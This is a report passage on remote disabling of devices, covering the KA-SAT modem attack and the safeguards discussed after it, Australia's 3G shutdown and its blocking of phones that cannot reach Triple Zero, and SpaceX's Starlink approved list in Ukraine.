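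### Which devices kept working

Inverters kept working if they were offline, and a stolen television could too. Both can do their main job without a connection, so a user who suspects a lock can avoid it by unplugging a cable or never entering a Wi-Fi password. A modem user cannot do this, because disconnecting the modem cuts off internet access just as the attack does. A lock that works over a network is therefore hardest to avoid on devices that need the network to do anything useful.

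Differences between networks also protected devices. KA-SAT's government and mobility customers stayed online, as did users of Viasat's other networks. Routers from companies other than ActionTec may have been undamaged, and may have disappeared from the scans only because the provider disconnected them.

Some devices survived because the attackers did not try to disable them. Black Lotus Labs found signs of the same malware at more than 330,000 internet addresses worldwide that October, but the attackers used only one of its control panels in the destructive attack. The lab had expected routers to fail at other providers too, but saw no such failures.

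### The danger that someone captures the channel

If a manufacturer can remotely disable every device it has sold, anyone who breaks into the system it uses could do the same. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) reported that the writer Cory Doctorow raised this objection after the Melitopol thefts. He argued that even moderately skilled hackers could use John Deere's locking tool because the company's security was poor.

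John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, was less worried. He told the same publication that attackers would have to go through one of the big manufacturers and then attack farm by farm, which would be inefficient. He also thought it was good that owners could track and disable stolen equipment.

The KA-SAT attack is strong evidence against the idea that attackers have to work customer by customer. A single intrusion at the operator disabled modems in several countries within two hours. The attack is more consistent with Fulton's other point, since the intruders first had to get into a large company's systems. Nobody has publicly shown that a hacker could disable tractors on the same scale.

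Solar inverters may be more exposed. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes security flaws in the platforms that Deye and Solarman use to manage solar installations. The affected systems account for about 195 gigawatts, or a fifth of the world's solar output. The flaws gave attackers an opportunity to take control of these systems, but no attacker was known to have used them for a mass shutdown before the researchers found them. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, has since added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*.

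Supporters of remote locks can reply that good safeguards make capture much less likely. Devices can refuse any command without a valid digital signature, and the maker can keep the signing key on a machine off its ordinary network. The maker can also require several people to approve a command before signing it, and release it in stages so that staff have time to notice a mistake or an intrusion before most devices receive it.

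Signing software updates would probably not have been enough to protect the KA-SAT modems. Viasat reported in 2022 that the attackers had used legitimate management commands, and that it had found no evidence that they had compromised the normal update process. The Record later gave a somewhat different account, in which the hackers reached a server that delivered updates. In both accounts, the modems accepted instructions that came through the operator's own systems. Signatures would have helped only if the modems had required one for every destructive command and the attackers had been unable to reach the signing key.

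Requiring several approvers protects against a stolen password or a single dishonest employee. Insiders are a realistic risk. Viasat looked into whether one had helped its attackers, and a Lumen engineer named a disgruntled employee as one of three possible culprits in the router attack. But the devices or the signing system have to enforce the requirement, because an intruder with an administrator's powers can ignore a rule that exists only as company policy.

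A staged release limits the damage even when the other safeguards fail, but it slows legitimate use by the same amount. Suppose KA-SAT had 100,000 modems and could disable no more than 1,000 an hour. An attacker with 45 minutes would have disabled at most 1,000 modems rather than 40,000 or more. The operator, however, would need 100 hours to disable the whole network for a legitimate reason. The limit also has to run on a system the attacker does not control, because a single modem cannot detect how many others have received the same command.

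Ordinary precautions might have prevented part of the KA-SAT attack. A speaker named Regan, quoted by Via Satellite (2023), asked why Viasat had lacked better access controls and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Colaluca conceded that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack. Viasat has since moved the service to new infrastructure. Colaluca said attackers keep returning but now have to change tactics far more often.

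None of these safeguards would have helped the owners of Deye inverters if Deye itself chose which units to shut down, because the company holds the keys, employs the approvers and sets the pace of any release. Only someone outside the company could have stopped the shutdown, much as Verizon briefly held up Samsung's update for the Note 7. Giving an outsider that power would bring back the approval step whose absence made the modem attack so fast.

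## Network shutdowns and the blocking of individual phones

The KA-SAT attackers had to send commands to tens of thousands of modems. An operator that permanently closes a network can cut off far more devices without sending them anything, and owners cannot keep a device online by refusing an update.

Mobile operators have closed many of their third-generation (3G) networks to free radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. Australia's last two 3G networks began to close on 28 October 2024. Australian carriers also blocked about 276,000 phones, most of which could otherwise have kept using 4G.

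### What a shutdown disables and what it spares

A mobile device can connect only to a transmitter that uses a format and frequency its radio supports. Once the last 3G transmitter in range shuts down, a 3G-only device can no longer call, text or use mobile data. The operator doesn't need a list of these devices or a way to contact their owners, because it only has to switch off its own transmitters. A shutdown therefore avoids most of the steps at which recalls miss devices.

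When a network shuts down, a device keeps working if it can connect another way, such as through Wi-Fi, 4G or a rival operator's 3G network. TPG, which runs Australia's Vodafone network, finished closing its 3G service in January 2024. *Requirements to identify and manage mobile phones unable to access the Triple* (2024), by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's telecoms regulator, reports that some TPG customers' phones probably continued to use Telstra's and Optus's 3G networks for emergency calls. A device that can roam in this way loses service only when the last network available to it closes.

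A network shutdown also leaves local functions intact. A burglar alarm can still sound its siren, though it can no longer alert a monitoring centre, and a connected car still drives. The network blocks on the Galaxy Note 7 likewise stopped calls but not charging.

An operator cannot shut down a network for only some devices. Besides phones, the Department of Infrastructure's *Australia's 3G networks have now been switched off* lists smart watches, tablets, security systems, farm monitoring equipment, personal medical alarms and lift phones among the devices that lost functions.

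### Why some 4G phones still needed 3G

A 3G network carries each call over a circuit reserved for it. A 4G network carries only data, so the phone has to convert the caller's voice into data using Voice over LTE (VoLTE). Some 4G phones cannot do this and drop back to 3G for every call. Others use VoLTE for ordinary calls but drop back to 3G when someone dials Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number.

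Phones that need 3G only for emergency calls are especially dangerous after a 3G shutdown. Their owners can still ring friends and browse the web, so they may not discover the fault until they try to call an ambulance, perhaps years later.

Australian technical standards have required emergency calling over VoLTE since 2018, but manufacturers and importers had until April 2020 to comply. Many older phones therefore lacked this feature. On 9 October 2024 the three carriers estimated that 297,000 phones would be unable to reach Triple Zero once all 3G networks closed.

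| How the phone connects | Estimated number | After the closure alone | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G for everything | 39,000 | No mobile service | No change |
| 4G for data, 3G for all calls | 59,000 | Data but no calls | No mobile service |
| 4G for data and ordinary calls, 3G for emergency calls | 199,000 | Everything except emergency calls | No mobile service |

The closure alone would have disabled only 13% of these phones. The other 258,000 would have kept working in part, and the government decided that carriers should block them.

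### The duty to identify, notify and block

In August 2024 the communications minister directed ACMA to write the blocking rules. Carriers and resellers had to identify phones that could not reach Triple Zero, notify the owners and stop serving the phones. A phone had to be able to make emergency calls on its own network and on the others. When its usual network is unavailable, a phone is supposed to connect to another one, which engineers call "camping on", to make an emergency call.

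How much notice owners got depended on when the carrier found the problem. For phones affected by the October closure, carriers could rely on warnings they had already sent and block the phones between 28 October and 1 November, according to ACMA's *Ensuring mobiles can reach 000 after the 3G shutdown*. For phones found later, ACMA says the carrier must notify the owner within five business days, send two more notices, and cut off the phone 28 to 35 days after the first notice. The carrier must also tell the owner where to get a cheap or free replacement, but it does not have to supply one.

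ACMA estimated that, over ten years, these rules would have a net benefit of A$67 million and voluntary action by the industry would have a net cost of A$37 million. The comparison could not have changed the outcome, because the minister's direction already bound ACMA. ACMA had also ruled out an industry code, partly because there was no time to write one before the closure.

To block a phone, a carrier refuses service to its IMEI number. The first eight of the 15 digits identify the model and the next six identify the individual handset, so a carrier can block one stolen phone or every phone of a certain model. New Zealand's carriers had listed individual Note 7s for blocking, whereas ACMA's guidance on the emergency-call rules describes carriers blocking and unblocking whole models. Blocking a model is quicker, but phones of the same model may run different software, and only some of them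 may be able to make emergency calls.

About 276,000 devices lost service immediately after 28 October, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). That was less than 1% of Australia's more than 30 million mobile phones. The total is close to the carriers' forecast, although the department does not say whether it includes the 3G-only phones, which needed no block.

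Few recalls have taken so many devices out of use in a week. But ACMA had defined success as replacing all 297,000 phones with ones that could make emergency calls, and there seems to be no public count of how many owners bought a replacement. Those who did not were no longer at risk of relying on a faulty phone, but they had no working mobile phone.

### Postponements and a late change of terms

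Australians first heard about the 3G closures in 2019, but according to ACMA, it became known only in February 2024 that some 4G phones would be affected. By then TPG had already closed its 3G network. Telstra had planned to close its own on 1 July 2024 and Optus on 1 September.

An Australian Senate committee held hearings that July and recommended on 1 August that both companies postpone their shutdowns. Both companies chose 28 October, which gave Telstra's customers almost four extra months and Optus' customers eight extra weeks. ACMA had no power to order a delay, because carriers decide when to close a network.

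The blocking rules came long after the notice of the closure. ACMA published a draft on 24 September and gave the public two weeks to respond. Parker (2026), in *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review Submission*, reports that the final version appeared on 24 October, four days before the shutdown. James Parker campaigns against the blocking and gave evidence to the Senate committee.

Phone companies had asked to disable only calls on the affected phones, which would have let customers still receive text messages explaining what to do. Telstra had been telling customers that data and texts would keep working, according to Parker, and started warning them that they would lose every service only at midday on Friday 25 October. The shutdown began on the Monday, so people who had decided to keep an old phone for maps or messages had one weekend to change their plans.

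Many owners acted before the deadline. Parker cites an official count of 516,875 affected phones on 1 October. If the 276,000 blocked devices were the remainder, the number was halving about every 30 days. If the 276,000 did not include the 39,000 3G-only phones, it was halving about every 38 days. This is similar to the last months of the Note 7 recall, when the number of phones still missing in the United States halved roughly every 32 days. Some of the fall may reflect corrections to the carriers' lists instead of new phones, since Parker argues that the October count wrongly included many phones that worked.

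At that pace, another month's delay would have roughly halved the number of people cut off. But the warnings and advertising were at their height because the deadline was close, so postponing it again might have slowed replacements.

### Carriers blocked different phones

The law required every phone to reach Triple Zero on all the remaining networks, so a model should have passed or failed everywhere, but each carrier drew up its own list. *Stop Telco 4G/5G Device Blocking & VoLTE Restrictions* (Ockerby, 2026) cites a May 2025 ABC report that Telstra and Optus were blocking phones inconsistently and that the regulator did not know how many phones were blocked. Ockerby lost service on a fairly new phone in October 2024. When two carriers disagree about a model, at least one is either blocking a phone that works or serving one that may fail.

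To judge what a phone model could do, the carriers studied network data and call records and consulted manufacturers and industry bodies. The department reports that an industry expert found these methods sound. But the carriers did not all have the same evidence. A carrier may have few records for a model it never sold, and imported phones can run different software from Australian ones that look identical. The department holds that a carrier must withdraw service if it cannot verify that such a phone can make emergency calls.

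That policy makes a blocklist almost an approved list, because a phone can lose service when there is no proof that it works. It protects better against failed emergency calls but also disables more working phones. Parker argues that thousands of the blocked phones could reach Triple Zero. He also accuses Optus of putting engineering prototypes and equipment other than phones on its list, and Telstra of blocking tablets.

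The minister's direction allowed carriers to exempt visitors' phones for up to 90 days, but Parker reports that Telstra and Optus cut off many of them on 28 October anyway. These are a campaigner's findings, and the carriers might dispute individual cases. Under the rules, a carrier may unblock a model that it later finds can make emergency calls. But owners cannot easily prove that a phone works, because the authorities ask people not to make test calls to Triple Zero.

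### The Samsung fault

In October 2025, a year after the shutdown, Telstra found 71 older Samsung models that the carriers had missed and that could not make emergency calls over Vodafone's network. iTnews' *Telstra finds firmware locked Samsung handsets to Vodafone for Triple-0 calls* reported that the phones' firmware, or built-in software, directed such calls to Vodafone's 3G service, which had closed in January 2024. The phones could still reach Triple Zero through Telstra or Optus.

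The department called the danger "very unlikely" to arise, because both Telstra and Optus would have to be unavailable in a place where Vodafone still had coverage. Telstra's *Keeping you safe* (2025) suggests that the call could fail more often, because when Telstra's own network is out of reach, the company promises a connection only where Optus has a stronger signal than Vodafone. TPG's customers were probably the most exposed, since Vodafone is their home network.

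Carriers had also known about parts of the problem for some time. TPG told the Senate it had alerted regulators at the end of 2023, according to SBS's *TPG reveals second possible fatality linked to triple-zero failure*. Telstra blamed Samsung and Vodafone for how the phones were set up, while TPG blamed the phones' original configuration.

Eleven of the 71 models could not be repaired. Optus' *Customer update* (2025) lists them, including the Galaxy S6 and S7. Telstra had blocked all eleven by 27 November 2025. Owners of the other 60 models could fix the fault with a software update. According to iTnews' *Samsung*, the company told a Senate inquiry in December that about 1.6 million phones had received the update and 98,000 without it were still connecting to Australian networks. Those 98,000 were about 6% of the repairable phones, with 60,000 on Telstra's network, 28,000 on Optus' and 10,000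 on TPG's.

The department later put the number of phones beyond repair at about 49,000. Combined with Samsung's figures, this gives about 1.75 million phones:

| Status | Phones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | About 1.6 million | 92% |
| Repairable but not updated in December 2025 | 98,000 | 6% |
| Beyond repair, to be blocked | About 49,000 | 3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. The total leaves out phones that had stopped connecting, so it counts phones in use, not all phones sold. It may also be incomplete, because iTnews' *Samsung triple zero firmware issue set to grow as inquiry nears* reported that TPG had learned of a small number of additional Samsung phones that needed an update or replacement.

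Telstra planned to start blocking the phones on 21 January 2026 if their owners had not updated them. An owner who missed the date could still install the update over Wi-Fi and then have mobile service restored, so the block was much easier to undo than one on a whole model. No carrier seems to have published how many of the 98,000 phones it blocked, or how many it reconnected after an update.

Another fault appeared in December 2025. Some OPPO A53s phones with early software could restart when the owner dialled 000, and Telstra gave those owners until 20 January 2026 to update. Testing and blocking had become an ongoing programme after the initial cut-off in October 2024. In May 2026, Aussie Broadband told customers in *The Emergency Call Service (ECS) Determination and incompatible mobile devices* (2026) that it would add more models to the blocklist as Optus found them.

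### The deaths linked to the phones

Two deaths drew attention to the Samsung fault. On 24 September 2025, a TPG customer's phone failed to reach Triple Zero in Wentworth Falls, west of Sydney. The department found no network outage and attributed the failure to outdated software. Information Age's *Govt left unaware of second Samsung Triple Zero death* reports that TPG's chief executive told the Senate the company had warned the customer for several months. He also said the customer had reached help through a relay service five minutes after the failed call.

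The department is more cautious because it could not establish who had made the calls, or whether they came before or after the person died. The call certainly failed, but nobody has shown publicly that this caused the death.

Another TPG customer died on 13 November after a Samsung phone failed to connect to Triple Zero. AAP's *Samsung customer dies after triple zero call failed* reported that TPG learned of the death only the following Monday, from the ambulance service. By then the carriers had begun warning the owners of affected phones, but the 28-day notice period had not ended. An immediate block might have prompted the owner to get another phone, or left the owner unable to call anyone. The notice period protects people from losing their phones without warning, but it also keeps phones with a known fault in use.

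These cases are separate from the Optus outage of 18 September 2025, which followed a firewall upgrade. News reports linked that outage to at least three deaths. Blocking old phones could not have prevented it, because the fault was in the network.

### What Australia changed in 2026

The main weakness was the lack of a complete and reliable list of which phones could make emergency calls on which network. In November 2025 the government began a testing programme with the University of Technology Sydney. It is also considering a shared register of phones that meet the rules, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian—Progress Report* (2026). A register would let carriers use the same evidence, though testers would still have to check each new software version.

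The Senate inquiry's final report, delivered in September 2026, examined eight failures of the emergency service between 2018 and July 2026 and made 11 recommendations, as Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026) reported. The committee recommended that a public body replace Telstra in answering emergency calls, that an independent inquiry examine ACMA's role, and that customers be able to use a rival's network whenever their own is unavailable. The committee's chair, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, accused ACMA of having "utterly failed" to regulate the phone companies.

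ACMA consulted on the blocking rules from 21 August to 14 September, according to its *Proposed updates to the Emergency Call Service Determination* (2026), and revised them in November. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* reported that testing had shown that some blocked phones could be made to work and that others might have failed only because of a temporary network problem. Whether a phone can call Triple Zero depends on the phone, its software and the network, any of which can change, but the original rules had treated the inability to call as a fixed property of the phone.

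A new technical standard for emergency calling has applied to phones supplied in Australia since 4 December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access*. The standard should reduce the number of faulty phones sold in shops, but not the number already in use or brought in by travellers. Samsung expects similar problems when carriers move calls from 4G to 5G, according to iTnews' *Samsung hits back, warns against old tech for triple zero*.

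### American alarms and cars

In the United States, AT&T closed its 3G network in February 2022, T-Mobile in July and Verizon in December. Verizon had planned to close its network at the end of 2019. ACMA's review describes the US closures as industry-led, with long notice and free replacement phones towards the end.

Alarms were harder to replace than phones. An alarm company usually had to send a technician to fit a new radio, and the pandemic made home visits difficult. In 2021 a trade group, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee, asked the federal telecoms regulator to make AT&T delay closing its 3G network. The group estimated that around 2 million security, fire and medical alarms would still depend on it. AT&T nevertheless closed the network in February 2022. An alarm without an upgrade could still sound in the house, but it could not summon help unless it had another connection.

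Many older cars lost automatic crash notification, which contacts an emergency centre after a serious collision. Some carmakers offered new hardware or software, while others let the service end. Because the car drove as before, an owner could easily miss the loss, as could the owner of a 4G phone that fails only on emergency calls.

### Britain's Radio Teleswitch

Britain had a similar problem with a much older network. Since the 1980s, the Radio Teleswitch Service has used the BBC's long-wave radio broadcasts to send signals that switch electricity meters between peak and off-peak prices. In many homes, the signals also turn storage heaters and hot water on and off. As the transmitting equipment neared the end of its life, the energy industry set 30 June 2025 as the closing date, after an earlier postponement.

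Suppliers had to visit each home and install a new meter, usually a smart one. More than 300,000 of the old meters were still in use in June 2025. The industry then dropped the plan for a single cut-off and began ending the service in stages.

A house keeps its electricity when the signal stops, but the energy regulator, Ofgem, warned that heating and hot water might stay on, stay off or run at the wrong times. A heater stuck on can be worse than one that has stopped. What a device does after its network closes depends on how the manufacturer designed it to behave without a signal.

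### Why the final date keeps moving

Operators in Australia, Britain and the United States gave years of notice and postponed at least some closures, yet hundreds of thousands of devices in each country still depended on the old service near the end. Advance notice mainly helps people who can act on it. Phone owners could buy a new handset in an afternoon, and the number of affected phones in Australia fell quickly in the last month. British households and American alarm customers often had to wait for a technician, so the number of available appointments limited how quickly they could switch.

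The last users of a service are often those whom a cut-off could hurt most. ACMA expected the affected phone owners to include many elderly people and people on low incomes. Governments therefore have a good reason to ask for more time, even when most users have already moved on. AT&T kept to its date despite the objections, whereas Britain's energy industry chose to stop in stages. Either service could have been ended at once, so the speed of the final step depended on how much harm the operator was willing to let the remaining users bear.

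## The approved list for Starlink terminals in Ukraine

In early February 2026, SpaceX cut off service to every Starlink terminal in Ukraine that was not on the Ukrainian government's approved list. A Starlink terminal is a portable dish that connects to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. Russian troops depended on terminals bought abroad, and these lost service along the whole front within about a day. This is the closest precedent for disabling hardware that has already reached an adversary, because the holders were hostile, had used other people's names to hide their identities, and badly wanted to keep their devices working.

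### How a terminal depends on permission

A Starlink terminal is of little use unless SpaceX carries its data. When someone switches it on, it identifies itself to the network, and SpaceX decides whether to serve it. The company can take into account the terminal's identity, location and speed. For example, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that SpaceX refuses service inside Russia, but that a terminal began to work as soon as it came near the Ukrainian border.

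As in a network shutdown, the holder has no update to refuse. Staying offline reportedly kept some Deye inverters running, but it would not keep a Starlink terminal working.

Blocking a terminal does not damage it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's guide *How to complete Starlink verification* told owners that a blocked terminal would work again once it was on the list. The Insider's *No connection* describes a video, posted by a pro-war channel, of Russian soldiers using a terminal as a lunch table.

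### How Russian forces obtained terminals

SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia. Nordsint (2026) traced Russian product-conformity filings and found that importers bought terminals elsewhere and activated them through accounts in third countries, often in Europe. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes front men who held the accounts. SpaceX could mistake such a terminal for one owned by an ordinary customer travelling abroad. AI chip smugglers use shell companies similarly.

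Russian forces were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023, according to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026). In spring 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, promised to restrict this use as far as possible, but it grew. In *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, Naber (2026) reports that a shop in the occupied city of Kreminna sold terminals to soldiers. Replacements were so easy to buy that destroying terminals one at a time achieved little. A Ukrainian drone operator told Naber that when his unit destroyed a terminal, a new one was in place by the next morning.

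### From the speed limit to the cut-off

The decision to act came after Russian units began mounting terminals on attack drones, which let operators steer the drones by live video far behind the front. On 26 January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to Khimich. The next day another reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Fedorov, by now defence minister, took the evidence to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. The Ukrainians also brought a plan, according to an article from The Atlantic republished by the Italian foundation Astrid.

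SpaceX first imposed a speed limit in late January. Fast-moving terminals lost their connection, which cut off most drones but not dishes on the ground. Reported thresholds range from 70 to 90 km/h. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives a range of about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the drones' cruising speed.

Fedorov announced the approved list on 2 February. The first batch of registrations closed at 23:59 on 3 February, and Russian terminals began to fail the following evening.

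Accounts of the cut-off differ by several days. Khimich treats the rules as in force from 2 February, Naber gives 4 February, and *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, published by the Warsaw research centre OSW, gives 5 February. TechSpot reported that Musk had already written on 1 February that SpaceX's steps against Russian use seemed to have worked. He must have meant the speed limit, because the first batch was still open.

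The outages most likely began on the evening of 4 February. The Insider's *Russian war bloggers report Starlink outages after Kyiv announces “whitelists”* cites several Russian channels that reported failures then, and internet traffic fell that day. Most of the complaints and Fedorov's confirmation came on 5 February.

The list therefore took effect about two days after its announcement, far faster than any recall or network shutdown. But Russian forces had been using Starlink for at least two years by then.

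### Why a blocklist would not have been enough

Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it. In the ministry's announcement, *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, Fedorov called an approved list the only technical solution. He did not explain why, but a blocklist would have required someone to identify which terminals were in Russian hands.

The Insider estimates that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals, only half of which had come through official channels. Blocking the other half would also have cut off Ukrainian soldiers who relied on terminals that they or their supporters had bought privately. The total is uncertain. The Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* mentions more than 50,000 terminals sent over four years, whereas Kolomychenko says the Ukrainian military alone has hundreds of thousands.

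SpaceX could see roughly where a terminal was, but it could not tell from the location which side was using it. Russian and Ukrainian positions were often intermingled, and Ukrainian units used Starlink over occupied territory.

In Myanmar a few months earlier, location had been a much better guide to which terminals to disable. In October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected online scam compounds. Starlink had no licence to operate in the country, and the compounds were known sites, so SpaceX could pick out terminals by location and, in effect, put them on a blocklist. The army seized about 30 terminals when it raided one of the largest compounds that month, so the remote shutdown reached more than 80 times as many.

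The figure of 2,500 comes from SpaceX, which does not seem to have published how many terminals the compounds had, so the completion rate is unknown. It is also unclear how many of the 2,500 belonged to neighbours. Clinics, aid workers and others in Myanmar also use Starlink, because the military government often cuts ordinary internet access.

A hypothetical example shows the errors each kind of list produces. Suppose that 30,000 of 200,000 terminals are in hostile hands, and investigators can identify 60% of these for a blocklist. If the government instead sets up an approved list, 95% of friendly users register in time and the enemy fraudulently registers 1,000 terminals.

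| | Blocklist | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile terminals still working | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Friendly terminals cut off | None | 8,500 |
| A newly smuggled terminal | Works until someone identifies it | Does not work unless someone registers it |

The approved list leaves far fewer of the targeted terminals working than a blocklist would, but it cuts off thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. In practice, a blocklist would also cut off some innocent users, as Australia's phone blocking did.

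An approved list's errors are also easier to discover than a blocklist's. Friendly users who lose service notice at once and have every reason to register, so the figure of 8,500 should fall within days, whereas hostile users missed by a blocklist keep quiet. The last row of the table matters most in a long war, because a blocklist would have had to keep adding the terminals sold by the shop in Kreminna.

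### The Ukrainian users who lost service

Because service was refused by default, Ukrainians had to prove they were entitled to a connection they were already using, and they had less than two days to get into the first batch. The armed forces could submit their terminals through DELTA, a secure battlefield management system. Civilians had to go in person to a public service centre, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. Many of the centres were running on backup electricity after Russian strikes on the power grid, and there were queues from early morning.

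Businesses were supposed to register online from 3 February, but the service had not opened on the 5th, when UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* quoted Fedorov as saying it would be available soon. A company that waited for the service could have lost its connection before it was able to apply.

SpaceX updated the list once a day, and the ministry asked people to allow up to 48 hours. An owner whose terminal stayed offline could not check whether it was on the list. The ministry, when asked how to appeal against a block, replied that this was a security matter and that details would come later.

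A soldier told Politico that some unregistered Ukrainian military terminals had also gone offline, according to The War Zone. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said the cut-off had affected only units that had been slow to submit their privately owned terminals. According to OSW, he also said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time and that the cut-off had caused the Ukrainian forces no serious problems. He was defending his own ministry's policy, but a Ukrainian serviceman quoted by The Insider also said Starlink was "generally working" that night.

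There seems to be no public count of wrongful disconnections. Most of them probably lasted a few days at most, since registration restored service, but even a few hours without communications could have been fatal for a unit under attack.

### How many terminals stopped working

Internet traffic is the best measure of the scale of the disconnection. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% and then stayed at 25% to 30% of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. The article cites Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, and matching figures from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic.

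The 75% drop in traffic does not mean that Russians held three-quarters of the terminals. If the 100,000 terminals from official channels all stayed online, SpaceX disconnected at most half of the total, and each disconnected terminal would have had to carry, on average, at least three times as much data as each of the rest. That is possible, since live drone video uses a lot of data and a whole unit may share one dish. But some of the lost traffic may have come from civilians in occupied areas, or from Ukrainians who never registered.

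Fedorov later said that the number of Russian video streams from the front had fallen 11-fold, which would be a drop of about 91%, according to dev.ua's *Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75% after terminal verification*. This is the closest figure to a completion rate, but it counts streams rather than terminals and comes from the minister responsible for the policy.

A Ukrainian hacker group collected the locations of nearly 2,500 disconnected Russian terminals by setting up fake services on the messaging app Telegram that offered to restore them, The Insider reports. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. The 2,500 is a rough minimum for the number of terminals disconnected, and the true total was presumably much higher, because most Russian units would not have fallen for the trick.

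Some terminals came back online after paid Ukrainian intermediaries registered them. In July 2026 the Ukrainian security service (SSU) reported that one agent's network had registered more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces before the SSU blocked them.

### The effect on the fighting

Ukrainian officials described the result as a catastrophe for the enemy. The most direct evidence supports a milder version of this claim. A Ukrainian brigade played Naber dozens of intercepted conversations in which Russian soldiers complained that they had lost their connection and drone images. One of the brigade's reconnaissance operators said that artillery and mortar fire dropped drastically the same day. The brigade chose which recordings to play, but Russian pro-war bloggers, who had no reason to favor Ukraine, gave similar accounts. One of them, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control over parts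 of the front had returned to its 2022 level.

Russia's defence ministry denied that the cut-off had affected its drone units. The blog Events in Ukraine (2026) gave another reason to doubt its impact, citing Russian channels that said only about 10% of military communications relied on Starlink. Even if that is correct, those may have been the communications that mattered most to drone crews and assault groups near the front.

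The combat statistics are weaker evidence than they look. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the fall began two days before the cut-off, and the 1 February figure was unusually high compared with the January and February average of about 180 a day.

Ukrainian forces also regained territory, about 200 square kilometres in less than a week in mid-February, according to calculations based on maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. The Insider also cites an estimate of 49 square kilometres, and Ukrainian media reported up to 300. The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* notes that the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the areas as a grey zone, not as liberated.

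NATO officials credited the Starlink cut-off with these gains, but two other things had also changed by then. The Insider points out that Ukraine had moved large contingents to the sectors where it advanced. On 10 February, the Russian authorities also began to slow down Telegram, which many of their own units used to send coordinates and share drone footage. The main Ukrainian gains came just afterwards, between 11 and 15 February. Russian forces kept advancing elsewhere, and OSW reported that they had captured the town of Shakhove, north of Pokrovsk, around the time of the cut-off.

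The cut-off very probably made the Ukrainian advance easier, but nobody can say how much of the ground gained was due to it. Kolomychenko expected it to inconvenience the Russian army and make it less efficient, but not to cause a collapse of command, and that is what happened in the following weeks.

The effect on long-range drones is clearer. The Russian drone unit Rubikon had regularly published videos of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The Insider reported later in February that the unit had posted no videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear since the start of the month. The approved list may have contributed little to this change, though, because the speed limit came first and was aimed at these drones.

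### Substitutes and recovery

Russian units began replacing Starlink within days. By 9 February, Beskrestnov had reported mass deliveries of terminals for the Russian satellite systems Yamal and Express. Other units went back to radios and field telephones, laid fibre-optic cable or relayed Wi-Fi from one antenna to the next.

All of these were worse than Starlink. Yamal's satellites orbit much higher, which delays the signal, and its dishes are large enough to reveal a command post. Soldiers complained that wind or snow knocked the dishes out of alignment. Ukrainian drones attacked the Wi-Fi antennas and the people installing them. Anyone with the right receiver could listen to radio calls. Russian shelling had still picked up again by mid-February, but Naber reports that it fell mainly on positions the Russians had mapped long before.

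Forecasts of how long the advantage would last ranged from about three months to about six. The analyst Ivan Stupak gave the shorter estimate in The Moscow Times, and a Ukrainian drone commander gave the longer one in Euromaidan Press's *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*. In February, Russia's own low-orbit network, Rassvet, seemed far from ready, with only 16 satellites finished and launches not due until later in the year. But by November, Russia was using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026).

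That was nine months after the cut-off. Rassvet's early satellites may restore only part of what Russian troops lost, but an adversary that can build a substitute will not stay cut off permanently. The approved list gave Ukraine time. Even so, in July Fedorov named it his top achievement as defence minister, according to NV.

Khimich argues from the fraudulent registrations that a service open to mass civilian use cannot reliably keep out hostile users, so a government has to restrict civilian access or accept some abuse. He is right that the list let hostile users through. But those 1,000 terminals are a much smaller problem than terminals on open sale in a shop, because registering them involved some risk and expense, and the authorities could block them again once they caught the agent.

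### When the limits fell on Ukraine

The same controls, meant to protect Ukraine, later disrupted its own drones. Ukrainian military drones also fly faster than the February speed limit allows, but special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, exempted them. On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents, drones with these accounts began to lose their connection in flight. Reuters' sources said the order came from the White House.

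Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the connection first failed above 160 km/h, then the next day at only 60 to 80 km/h, before the limit rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold rose to 160 km/h on the 15th and that service was still not fully restored on the 16th. Several operations failed. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones at a Ukrainian charity, suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault, which would have looked the same to users on the ground.

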